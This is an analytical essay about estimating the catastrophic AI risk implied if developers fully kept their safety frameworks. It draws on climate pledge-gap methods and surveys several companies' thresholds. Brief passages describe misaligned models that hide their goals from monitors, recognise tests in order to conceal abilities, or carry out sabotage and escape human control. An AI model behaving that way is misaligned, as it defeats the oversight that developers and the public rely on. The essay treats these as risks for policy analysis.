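# The overall AI risk implied by developers' safety frameworks if every one were fully honored

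## Climate pledges, AI safety frameworks and the question that joins them

Companies that train the most capable AI models have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how each company will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its own models. If every company kept every promise in its framework, how much catastrophic risk would remain, and would it rise or fall over time?

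Climate analysts add up governments' pledges to cut greenhouse-gas emissions and estimate how much the planet would still warm if governments fulfilled them all. A similar analysis for AI would combine the safety commitments of perhaps a dozen companies and estimate the probability of disaster if the companies fulfilled all of them.

### What a pledge-gap estimate is for

The best-known estimate comes from Climate Action Tracker, a project of the research groups Climate Analytics and NewClimate Institute. Its analysts assess whether the national pledges, taken together, would put the world on a path consistent with the Paris Agreement. They separately assess whether each country's current policies will meet its own target. The target gap is the difference between the outcome aimed for and the outcome if governments keep all their pledges. The implementation gap instead compares the outcome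 aimed for with the outcome under current policies.

Climate Action Tracker's *Emissions Gaps* (2026) put the target gap for 2035 at 17 to 24 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and the implementation gap at 24 to 29 billion. Both are measured from the same Paris-aligned pathway, so the difference between them, very roughly 5 to 7 billion tonnes, is the part of the shortfall that comes from governments missing their targets. Most of the shortfall would remain even if every government met its targets. Meeting the 2030 and 2035 targets would also lower projected warming by 2100 only slightly, from 2.7°C under current policies to 2.6°C, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

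The estimate is useful because weak promises and broken promises need different remedies. Without it, people can easily argue about one when the other causes most of the harm. Governments need better monitoring and enforcement if the main problem is broken promises, but if it is weak promises, even perfect enforcement would leave most of the gap open.

Critics of AI developers often complain both that developers don't do what their frameworks require and that the frameworks require too little. A pledge-gap estimate for AI would show how much of the remaining risk comes from each problem.

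### What a safety framework is

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) describes these frameworks as risk management policies for keeping the risks of frontier AI "to an acceptable level", and divides them into four parts. In these, the developer explains which routes to catastrophe it worries about, how it will gather evidence about a model's abilities, which safety measures it considers adequate for a given level of ability, and how it will make sure it follows its own rules.

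METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their commitment "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Eight of the twenty had not published a framework when that paper came out. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025. Much of the content of these frameworks is voluntary, though California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers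 to publish a framework and comply with it.

A generic example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon.

It first sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Here the threshold might be that the model can significantly help someone with basic scientific training make and release such a weapon.

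The developer then tests the model. Its staff might ask the model hard questions about laboratory work and compare its answers with those of biologists. They might also run an uplift trial, which compares how well novices do related tasks with and without the model. The testers have to try to draw out everything the model can do, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. They also have to repeat the tests, since a model's abilities can change during training and even after release, as people find better ways to use it.

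If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must put safeguards in place, which are measures that lower the risk from a model. In this case, the developer might add filters that block requests for help with weapons and tighten security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters.

The last part is the condition for halting. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer does not release the model, and at a more dangerous threshold it may also have to stop training.

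Developers have acted on this sort of rule. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies treated this uncertainty as enough reason to act, although the tests had not shown that the models were that dangerous.

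Commitments to halt are the least settled part of the frameworks. As of December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Anyone estimating what the frameworks would achieve if fully honored therefore has to specify which version they mean.

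Developers mostly write thresholds for four kinds of risk. A model could give a small group the expertise it lacks to kill a great many people with chemical or biological weapons. In a cyberattack, a model could find and exploit software flaws fast enough, or cheaply enough, for attackers to disable systems that a society depends on. A model could also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer did not intend, perhaps while hiding this from the people who monitor it. Finally, automated AI research could lead to models that train their own more powerful successors. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that this would greatly speed up AI progress and might take it out of human control.

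The frameworks cover these risks unevenly. Weapons, cyberattacks and automated research are the most common concerns in METR's comparison, while only some developers address misalignment directly. A developer can therefore follow its framework fully and still not address an entire category of risk.

### From promises to a quantity of risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a developer's safeguards are in place. In a hypothetical example, a model without safeguards would create a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe each year. If safeguards prevented nine in ten of those catastrophes, the residual risk would be 1 in 1,000 a year.

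Full compliance assumes that every developer does everything its framework commits it to, and no more. A careful developer with a vaguely worded framework gets no credit for its unwritten practices, so it can look worse than it is. Climate Action Tracker is more generous. Where a country's current policies will take its emissions below its own weak target, the analysts use the lower figure.

Implied risk is the combined risk that would remain if every developer fully honored its safety framework. It is the AI counterpart of the temperature that climate analysts calculate assuming governments meet their pledges. The target gap for AI would be the difference between the implied risk and the chosen target level.

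Full compliance does not eliminate the implied risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, examines developers' frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025). Its researchers think a framework should state how likely the developer is to overlook a dangerous ability altogether, to miss the moment when a model acquires one, or to find no adequate safeguard, and how much risk is left after all available safeguards. A developer can follow its own rules exactly and still fail in any of these ways. Missing the moment when a model acquires a dangerous ability has become a more pressing concern. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so such an ability could go undetected before release.

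MIRI complains that developers almost never answer these questions in their frameworks, which is also the main obstacle to calculating the overall risk. National climate pledges can usually be converted into tonnes of carbon dioxide and added together. Developers' promises can't be added this way because they take the form "if the model can do this, we will do that", which has no unit.

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold identifies something a model can do that may pose unacceptable risk without effective safeguards. A risk threshold specifies the unacceptable level of risk in numbers, such as the likelihood or severity of an outcome. If developers wrote their frameworks around risk thresholds, an analyst could take much of the information needed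 to estimate overall risk directly from the frameworks. But developers mostly use capability thresholds, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in many cases they do not explicitly link the capability to its potential impact in the world, so someone else has to establish that link.

Estimating the combined risk from all developers is harder because each framework governs only one company's decisions. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that individual developers cannot prevent system-level harms, and that policies can meet internal compliance standards and still fail when something goes wrong outside the company. Nobody is responsible for the total risk, which could grow even while every developer complies, since some reserve the right to relax their safeguards when a competitor has released a similar model with weaker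 ones. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines the dangers of this provision.

Implied risk could rise or fall over time. More capable models can do more damage, which raises the risk, but they also cross more thresholds, each of which requires the developer to add safeguards that lower it. The net effect depends on how well the safeguards at higher thresholds work against the capabilities that trigger them, and on whether developers change their commitments in the meantime.

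### What others have calculated, and the steps that remain

No one appears to have published an estimate of the risk these frameworks imply, but some studies have scored the frameworks and companies' conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks and found a median score of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of every one of its peers would score only 54%, which is evidence that the promises themselves are weak. Companies have also broken promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found them inconsistent in fulfilling earlier voluntary commitments, with the best results on measures such as watermarking and the worst on securing model weights. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies on 37 indicators that cover both promises and practice. Its highest overall grade in July 2026 was Anthropic's C+.

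These scores are useful for ranking companies, but they can't be converted into estimates of risk. A framework that scores 36% doesn't necessarily leave half the risk of one that scores 18%, and a single missing safeguard could matter more than everything the graders gave marks for.

The closest thing to an estimate comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he guessed that a very good responsible scaling policy, as people then called a safety framework, could cut risk perhaps tenfold if developers implemented it effectively. He expected strong signs of danger to appear before a catastrophe, and thought realistic requirements would then lead developers either to manage the danger or to pause.

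One commenter found the figure wild, arguing that a great deal depends on how hard it is to align advanced AI at all, and that a pause of a few years would not change that much. Christiano replied that he was imagining international regulation, not just voluntary adoption. He added that the standards need not separate safe systems from unsafe ones perfectly, as long as they flagged more than 90% of the unsafe cases. The commenter ended up estimating a reduction by a factor of about 1.25.

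Two well-informed people estimated how much very good policies, implemented very well, would reduce the risk. One estimated a tenfold reduction, which would remove 90% of the risk, and the other a 1.25-fold reduction, which would remove 20%. Neither was estimating the effect of the frameworks developers have actually written, and a ratio gives a level of risk only if the initial risk is known.

To get from the frameworks to a level, an analyst can borrow the climate method as a template and then work through these steps:

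1. Collect the commitments: establish which developers have made them, and what keeping them would require.
2. Decide how to treat commitments that hold or lapse depending on what competitors do.
3. Turn each framework into a level of residual risk.
4. Combine the developers' risks into one figure, allowing for the ways in which they overlap.
5. Project that figure forward, year by year, as models become more capable.
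6. Check whether developers are keeping their commitments, which is where an implementation gap would show up.
7. Choose a level of risk to compare the result with, and report the answer without hiding how uncertain it is.

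## How climate analysts turn national pledges into a temperature

Climate Action Tracker's analysts turn governments' climate plans, which promise different things in different forms, into a single temperature for the year 2100. To do this, they have to fill in a great deal that the governments left out. *Global emissions and temperature* describes the procedure, which the analysts repeat for several scenarios. In the least optimistic one, governments continue their current policies. In the next, they also meet their targets for 2030 and 2035. Two further scenarios cover later decades. One includes only binding long-term targets, and the more optimistic one includes every net-zero target that a government has announced.

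### Converting each promise into tonnes

The Paris Agreement requires countries to submit a new climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years. Some governments promise to cut emissions by a percentage of what their country emitted in a past year. Others promise to emit less for each unit of economic output, or less than they would have emitted without any climate policy. Analysts have to convert each pledge into the amount the country would emit in the target year.

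Suppose one country emitted 500 million tonnes in 2005 and promises a 40% cut from that level by 2035. Its target is 300 million tonnes. A second country promises to halve its emissions per dollar of output. If its economy doubles in size, it can keep that promise without cutting its emissions, but if its economy grows by only half, its emissions have to fall by a quarter. Analysts can't convert the second promise into tonnes without a forecast of the country's economic growth, and two careful analysts may well choose different forecasts.

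Analysts measure emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Countries also emit methane, nitrous oxide and other gases, which analysts convert into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause similar warming over a century. A tonne of methane counts as roughly 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

### Weak promises and conditional promises

The analysts' rule for weak targets is to use a country's expected emissions under current policies whenever those are lower than its target.

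For example, suppose country A has a target of 100 million tonnes, but its current policies will bring its emissions down to 80 million. Country B has a target of 50 million tonnes and is heading for 70 million. If an analyst adds the two targets, the total is 150 million tonnes, the same as under current policies. The pledges appear to achieve nothing, although country B has promised a real cut. Under the weak-target rule, the total is 80 plus 50, or 130 million tonnes, which reflects country B's promised cut of 20 million.

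Weak targets are common enough for this to matter. Tandon and Keating (2025), writing for the climate news site Carbon Brief, give Turkey and Russia as examples of countries whose emissions will probably fall faster than pledged. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributes to the United Nations' reports on the subject, observes that countries on track to meet their pledges have typically made unambitious ones.

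The rule's drawback is that it credits country A with lower emissions than it promised. If a new government repealed the policies and let emissions rise to 100 million tonnes, the country would break no pledge, yet the world would end up warmer than the "all pledges kept" figure. Under the stricter assumption of full compliance, country A would count at 100 million tonnes.

Other promises come with conditions. A poorer country might undertake to cut its emissions by 15% on its own and by 30% if richer countries help to pay for it. Only the first is an unconditional pledge. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which publishes an *Emissions Gap Report* every autumn, calculates the result both ways. As Tandon and Keating describe the 2025 edition, one scenario includes only unconditional pledges, and another assumes that the support arrives and governments keep their conditional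 pledges too. The conditional pledges would cut emissions in 2030 by about another 2 billion tonnes and lower projected warming from 2.5°C to 2.3°C.

UNEP's analysts can report results both with and without the outside funding on which some pledges depend, so they do not need to predict whether the money will come. This works because they can vary the funding assumption without changing any other country's emissions target.

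### Filling in the rest of the world

The countries that Climate Action Tracker assesses individually produced 81% of global emissions in 2010, excluding land use. For the remaining countries, the analysts either use another research group's tool for converting pledges into tonnes of emissions or assume business as usual. They generally don't estimate how much these countries' pledges would reduce emissions, because together these countries emit so little that even large cuts would barely change the global total.

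A target for 2035 doesn't cover the 65 years between then and 2100, so the analysts have to extend the pathway. They extend it using a database of scenarios collected for the Sixth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. The scenarios come from computer models of the economy, the energy system and land use, and they range from almost no climate policy to very strict policy.

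The analysts divide the world into five regions. They find where each region's promised emissions rank among the scenarios for that region, and assume that it keeps the same rank until 2100. If a region's promised emissions are higher than those in 60% of the scenarios, for example, the analysts give it the 60th-percentile emissions in 2050, 2060 and so on. Its emissions may fall a long way over the century, because they fall in many of the scenarios. The method holds constant the region's effort relative to the range of futures that modellers consider possible.

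The reasoning is that near-term action has lasting effects. Deep cuts in 2045 will be harder for a region that has built many coal plants by 2035, and easier for one that has built up a large solar industry. This is a sensible assumption, but it is the analysts' own, and the 2035 targets do not commit any government to any particular path after that date.

Projected warming in 2100 is 2.6°C if the analysts hold relative effort constant after 2035, and 2.1°C if they assume governments meet their binding long-term targets. This 0.5°C difference is about five times the difference made by whether governments keep their near-term promises.

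The analysts then add emissions from international shipping and aviation, which do not count towards any country's total, and from deforestation. They take the shipping and aviation figures from separate assessments. For deforestation, they start from a global business-as-usual pathway, divide it among countries and subtract any cuts those countries have proposed.

Land use is one of the less certain parts of the total. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), fossil-fuel emissions rose by between 0.4% and 1.1% in 2025, but a fall in land-use emissions slightly more than offset the rise from fossil fuels and other gases. Rogelj warns against celebrating, since land-use emissions are highly uncertain and vary from year to year.

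### From tonnes to degrees

The analysts now have a single total for the world's greenhouse-gas emissions in each year until 2100. To calculate the warming, they have to split these totals back into separate gases, because two pathways with the same totals can warm the planet differently. Methane traps a lot of heat but breaks down within a couple of decades, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. The analysts infer the likely mix of gases from published scenarios with similar totals.

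They then enter the emissions into MAGICC, a simplified climate model. The most detailed climate models simulate the circulation of the atmosphere and oceans but are far too slow to run for every set of pledges. MAGICC keeps only the main relationships, calculating how much of each gas stays in the air, how much extra heat the gases trap, and how much the surface warms as a result. Its developers adjusted it to reproduce the range of results from the detailed models.

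Scientists don't know exactly how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, how much carbon forests and oceans will keep absorbing, or how much air pollution particles cool the planet. The analysts therefore run MAGICC many times on the same emissions, each time with a different plausible combination of values for these quantities. Each run gives a temperature for 2100, and together the runs give a probability distribution.

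Climate Action Tracker's *CAT Thermometer* reports the median, the temperature that warming has an even chance of exceeding. If governments meet only their 2030 and 2035 targets, the median is 2.6°C, with a 66% chance of 2.8°C or less and a 10% chance of 3.5°C or more. If they also meet their binding long-term targets, the median falls to 2.1°C, still with a 10% chance of more than 2.9°C.

These probabilities describe uncertainty about the climate, given a particular emissions pathway. They don't cover the chance that a government abandons its target or that the assumption of constant effort is wrong. The analysts run separate scenarios for these possibilities, including one in which governments keep their promises, but don't say how likely each scenario is.

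### The latest results

UNEP's October 2026 report projects about 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries fully carry out their climate plans and 2.8°C if they continue with current policies, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). Rogelj gives UNEP's figure as 2.1°C for the most optimistic case, in which governments also reach all their net-zero targets. *One year on* (2026), published in January by Climate Resource, another group of analysts, gives ranges for the same three cases.

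| | Current policies | Near-term pledges kept | Long-term pledges kept as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP, October 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C | 2.1°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.6°C | 1.9°C |
| Climate Resource, January 2026 | 2.5–2.9°C | 2.3–2.6°C | 1.8–2.2°C |

UNEP and Climate Action Tracker agree well, though slightly less well than their matching 2.6°C figures for near-term pledges suggest. Jendrischik (2026), in *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, explains that UNEP's headline 2.8°C is the level that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, rather than a median, and that warming has a 10% chance of exceeding 3.4°C. UNEP used the same convention for its pledge scenarios in 2025. On that basis, Climate Action Tracker's figure for near-term pledges would be 2.8°C, about 0.2°C higher than UNEP's.

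The gap between what countries have promised and what they need to do is much more obvious when measured in tonnes. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog post that reproduces much of UNEP's executive summary, gives global emissions in 2025 as 58.4 billion tonnes, plus or minus 5.5 billion. Fully implementing the new plans would cut emissions by 11% to 15% by 2035, but UNEP's benchmark, the pathway that exceeds 1.5°C by the least that still seems possible, requires a cut of 45%. With all conditional pledges included, the gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes.

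That is a little below Climate Action Tracker's target gap of 17 to 24 billion tonnes, partly because the two groups use different benchmarks. UNEP's benchmark, a 45% cut from 2025 levels, leaves emissions of about 32 billion tonnes, whereas Climate Action Tracker compares the pledges with a pathway that reaches about 29 billion. Adding each group's gap to its benchmark gives the emissions it expects in 2035 if all pledges are kept, which are about 48 billion tonnes for UNEP and 46 to 53 billion for Climate Action Tracker. The groups largely agree about what governments have promised and disagree more about the benchmark.

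### How far the method moves the answer

UNEP's 2024 report projected 2.6°C to 2.8°C of warming if governments kept their pledges. The *Emissions Gap Report 2025* lowered the projection to 2.3°C to 2.5°C. Its abstract attributes 0.1°C of this 0.3°C fall to changes in method and adds that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would soon cancel another 0.1°C, so only about a third of the fall reflects progress that is likely to last.

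Tandon and Keating report that the emissions gap for 2030 shrank slightly in the 2025 estimates, although UNEP found that the new national plans had "no effect" on it. The decrease came entirely from updated emission trends and changes to the method.

In 2026 the pledge figure went back up to 2.6°C. UNEP, quoted by ABC News, attributed the rise to the United States' formal exit from the Paris Agreement and to revised estimates of past emissions. ABC News puts the increase at about 0.1°C, which is consistent with measuring from the upper end of the 2025 range, the figure for unconditional pledges. Anne Olhoff, the report's lead author, thinks the change in American policy alone will add about 0.1°C.

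New data about the past can change a forecast for 2100 because many pledges are percentage cuts from a past year's emissions. If researchers revise the 2005 emissions of the country in the earlier example from 500 million tonnes to 520 million, its promised 40% cut allows it to emit 312 million tonnes instead of 300 million, even though the government has not changed its pledge.

Climate Action Tracker's pledge figure did not change in 2026. Its analysts had already accounted for the American withdrawal in 2025, and they estimate that removing the American targets adds 0.06°C to 0.07°C. The figure for current policies rose from 2.6°C to 2.7°C, mostly because of updated historical data and refined projections. Before that revision, the current-policy and near-term pledge figures were both 2.6°C, so meeting the 2030 and 2035 targets would have made no difference to one decimal place. After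 the revision, meeting them would lower the projection by 0.1°C. Differences this small are limited evidence about whether broken promises or weak promises are the bigger problem.

The benchmark can also change. Until 2025, UNEP compared pledges with pathways in which emissions started to fall around 2020. Emissions rose instead, and in 2026 UNEP replaced those pathways with new ones in which strong action begins in 2025. This change reduced the 2035 gap with conditional pledges from 25 billion tonnes to 16 billion. The gap shrank because the best outcome still available has got worse, with warming peaking at around 1.7°C to 1.8°C, compared with 1.6°C in the earlier pathways. Rogelj stresses that the smaller gap is not a sign of progress.

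UNEP's practice of publishing these breakdowns is worth copying. An analyst who made yearly estimates of the risk implied by AI developers' frameworks would change the method often, probably far more often than climate analysts do, because the field is new. If the estimate fell by a third, readers would want to know whether the developers had promised more or the analyst had changed an assumption. The analyst could show this by also applying the new method to the previous year's frameworks and publishing the result.

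### Temperature scores for companies

AI companies differ from national governments in many ways, so the closest existing parallel may be the temperature scores that financial data providers give to individual firms. A provider might report that a steelmaker has an "implied temperature rise" of 2.4°C, meaning that the world would warm by about 2.4°C if everyone exceeded their fair share of emissions to the same extent as the steelmaker.

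Methods vary, but a typical provider starts with the amount of carbon dioxide the world could still emit while keeping warming to a chosen level. It gives the firm a share of that budget based on factors such as its industry and size. It then uses the firm's own targets to project its emissions and calculates the percentage by which they would exceed its share. Finally, it assumes the whole world exceeds its budget by the same percentage and converts the excess into degrees of warming.

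The last conversion, from emissions to temperature, is simple because warming rises roughly in proportion to the total amount of carbon dioxide emitted. According to UNEP's summary, as reproduced by Desdemona Despair, about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide raise peak warming by around 0.1°C.

Suppose the world could emit another 1,000 billion tonnes and stay at 2°C. A provider gives a firm a share of 100 million tonnes and expects it to emit 150 million, 50% more than its share. If the whole world overshot by 50%, it would emit an extra 500 billion tonnes and warm by a further 0.25°C, so the firm scores 2.25°C.

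A second provider divides up the budget by revenue instead of past emissions, and gives the same firm only 75 million tonnes. The firm's overshoot is then 100%, and its score is 2.5°C. A third uses the same share as the second but doubts that the firm will meet its targets, so it expects emissions of 180 million tonnes. The overshoot is 140%, and the score is 2.7°C. All three providers use the same climate science and agree about what the firm has emitted so far and what it has promised.

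Real providers often give the same company quite different scores because of choices like these. They also differ on whether to include emissions from a firm's suppliers and from customers using its products, which can be many times larger than the firm's own. When an airline burns fuel, for instance, the emissions can count against the airline, the oil company and the aircraft manufacturer. That may be reasonable when judging each company separately, but it means that nobody can add up the scores to get a total for the world.

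The weakest part of these scores is the firm's fair share, on which they depend completely. Analysts do not need fair shares to calculate a global temperature from countries' pledges, because they can add up the emissions. Anyone trying to say what level of global risk a single AI developer's framework was "consistent with" would face the same problem as those scoring firms, because they would first have to decide how much risk the whole industry may create and how much of it to assign to that developer.

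### What makes the climate calculation possible

Analysts can turn national pledges into a temperature as well as they do because the climate problem has a common unit, nearly additive emissions, a tested physical model and an agreed goal.

Analysts compare pledges in a common unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. The unit is partly a convention, since analysts have to split the gases apart again before running MAGICC, but it lets them compare a promise about Indonesian forests with one about German power stations. Governments also measure and report their emissions in this unit, so analysts know roughly where each country is starting from. Analysts have no such unit or starting point for AI developers' promises.

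Analysts can add countries' emissions together because a tonne of carbon dioxide has almost the same effect on global temperature wherever it comes from. The sum is only a first approximation, since countries influence each other's emissions, for example when a factory moves abroad to escape a carbon tax or when one country's investment makes solar panels cheaper for everyone. An analyst who leaves out a country with 1% of the world's emissions can therefore be wrong about at most roughly 1% of the total, which is why Climate Action Tracker can treat its unassessed countries so roughly. A small AI developer with poor safeguards, however, could account for most of the combined risk, so leaving it out might make the estimate far too low.

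The physical model matters because it turns total emissions into an outcome people care about, and scientists can check it. Climate Action Tracker runs MAGICC with historical emissions and gets a median warming of about 1.3°C for 2024. ABC News puts actual warming at about 1.4°C in late 2026. UNEP used a different simplified model, FaIR, for its 2025 projections, so the projections don't all depend on one model. A model that converted safeguards into a probability of catastrophe could not be checked this way, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare it with.

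Governments have also agreed on a goal. In the Paris Agreement, they committed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Analysts take that goal as given, though they still argue about which emissions pathway best represents it, and the new benchmarks of 2026 changed the size of the gap by 9 billion tonnes. AI developers have no shared number, because each company that signed up to the Seoul commitments chooses its own threshold for intolerable risk.

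## Which developers have made commitments, and what keeping them would require

The twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Twelve of them have one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

METR listed these twelve in December 2025, and the March 2026 revision of *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* has the same list. The paper also names six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI in China, Mistral AI in France, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Inflection AI in the United States. IBM and Samsung also signed but are not among the twelve. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the leading Chinese developers, had neither signed nor published a framework.

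Twelve of the 20 signatories have a framework, or 12 of 22 developers if Alibaba and DeepSeek are included. This coverage is much higher when weighted by capability, because the twelve include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But several companies without frameworks, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Mistral, publish the weights of many of their models. Anyone can run these models without the developer's filters, and the developer can't recall them.

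An analyst has no specific commitments to count for these companies. Signing the Seoul commitments doesn't change this, because signatories agree to stay below thresholds they set themselves, and these companies haven't published any. The analyst still has to estimate what they will do, much as Climate Action Tracker assumes business as usual for some of the countries it doesn't assess.

### Anthropic

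Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, lists capability thresholds in a table with one column for what the company plans to do and another for what it recommends the whole industry do. Anthropic believes that following the recommendations would keep catastrophic risk "reliably low", but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

One threshold covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ones. These include classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), checks on which users may bypass the classifiers, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security for the model's weights. Anthropic expects these protections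 to meet its recommendation for the industry but doesn't guarantee that they will, because attackers keep adapting.

At the next threshold, a model can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic plans to apply the same protections to a wider range of requests and to advise policymakers on early detection. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which even a well-funded team would be unlikely to get around the safeguards reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights.

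Another threshold covers misaligned AI systems that people rely on heavily, at first mostly inside AI companies, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences later. For this threshold, Anthropic commits to reporting on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall level of risk.

The threshold for automated research applies when models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also applies if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate and AI's own contribution plausibly explains much of the increase. Anthropic would then recommend that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by leading states and the developer's own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to finish some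 ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and use AI to check the logs, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish the results for outside review. Completing this plan would not guarantee that Anthropic could make the argument it recommends.

The two columns work much like a pledge and a benchmark. The difference between them shows how Anthropic itself describes a target gap, in words rather than numbers.

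### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping people with basic training create known biological threats. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen.

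If a model reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have strong enough security while developing it and safeguards against misuse before releasing it. If a model reaches High only in self-improvement, OpenAI needs only the security. If a model reaches Critical in any of the three categories, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security would be adequate at that level.

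OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is harder to reach than Anthropic's threshold for automated research. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's threshold is to cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, and sustain that for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the rate of progress, though the comparison is rough because the two companies measure progress differently. OpenAI's promise is stronger, because it would have to stop once it crossed its threshold, while Anthropic would have to carry out a programme of work.

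Misalignment isn't one of OpenAI's main categories, but the company's staff must write a report on safeguards against it when a model is highly capable in one of those categories and can also carry out a long dangerous task without human direction.

The companies also describe catastrophe differently. OpenAI considers harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic writes of existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A pandemic that killed 20,000 people would clearly meet OpenAI's definition but might not meet Anthropic's. Even if both companies published a probability of catastrophe, the two figures would not be directly comparable.

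Each company also has a second document, written to meet legal requirements. In announcing its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI (2026) explained that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* warns that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025. It makes sense to start from each company's main safety framework and add anything in the legal document that binds the company further.

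### Google DeepMind and the other developers

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which was at version 3.0 in December 2025, covers more kinds of risk than either of these. According to METR, it has thresholds for misuse (including harmful manipulation), automated AI research and misalignment. The company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause harm in one of those ways.

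Its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons is closer to a statement of risk than most. A model reaches the threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to increase expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm combines an event's likelihood and severity, so it is the right kind of quantity for estimating implied risk. But the threshold doesn't specify a number for how much additional expected harm is too much.

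The table summarizes METR's findings in December 2025 for the ten frameworks other than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. A "yes" means METR found a provision of that kind, however firm or vague.

| Developer | Main risks covered | Capability thresholds | Condition for halting deployment | Condition for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
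| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, self-replication | Yes | No | Yes |
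| Naver | Misuse, loss of control | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Malicious use, harmful outputs | No | No | No |

Meta starts from the disasters it wants to prevent and describes how each might happen. In one scenario, a model breaks into a company's fully patched network from start to finish without human help. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios. Meta promises to stop development if it can't reduce the risk. Its framework doesn't cover loss of control.

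Microsoft grades each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical. A model that gives someone with a science degree meaningful help with a known CBRN weapon rates as high, and one that significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person rates as critical. The company uses qualitative descriptions because it wants flexibility while the science of risk assessment is young.

Amazon promises that when a model crosses one of its thresholds, the development team will apply "appropriate safeguards". xAI relies more on numerical test results than most developers do, but it says it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures. Nvidia bases its risk categories on a model's abilities, intended use and autonomy, and it doesn't set the kind of thresholds the other large companies do.

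### Four kinds of promise

These frameworks contain promises of four kinds, and an analyst can't treat them all alike.

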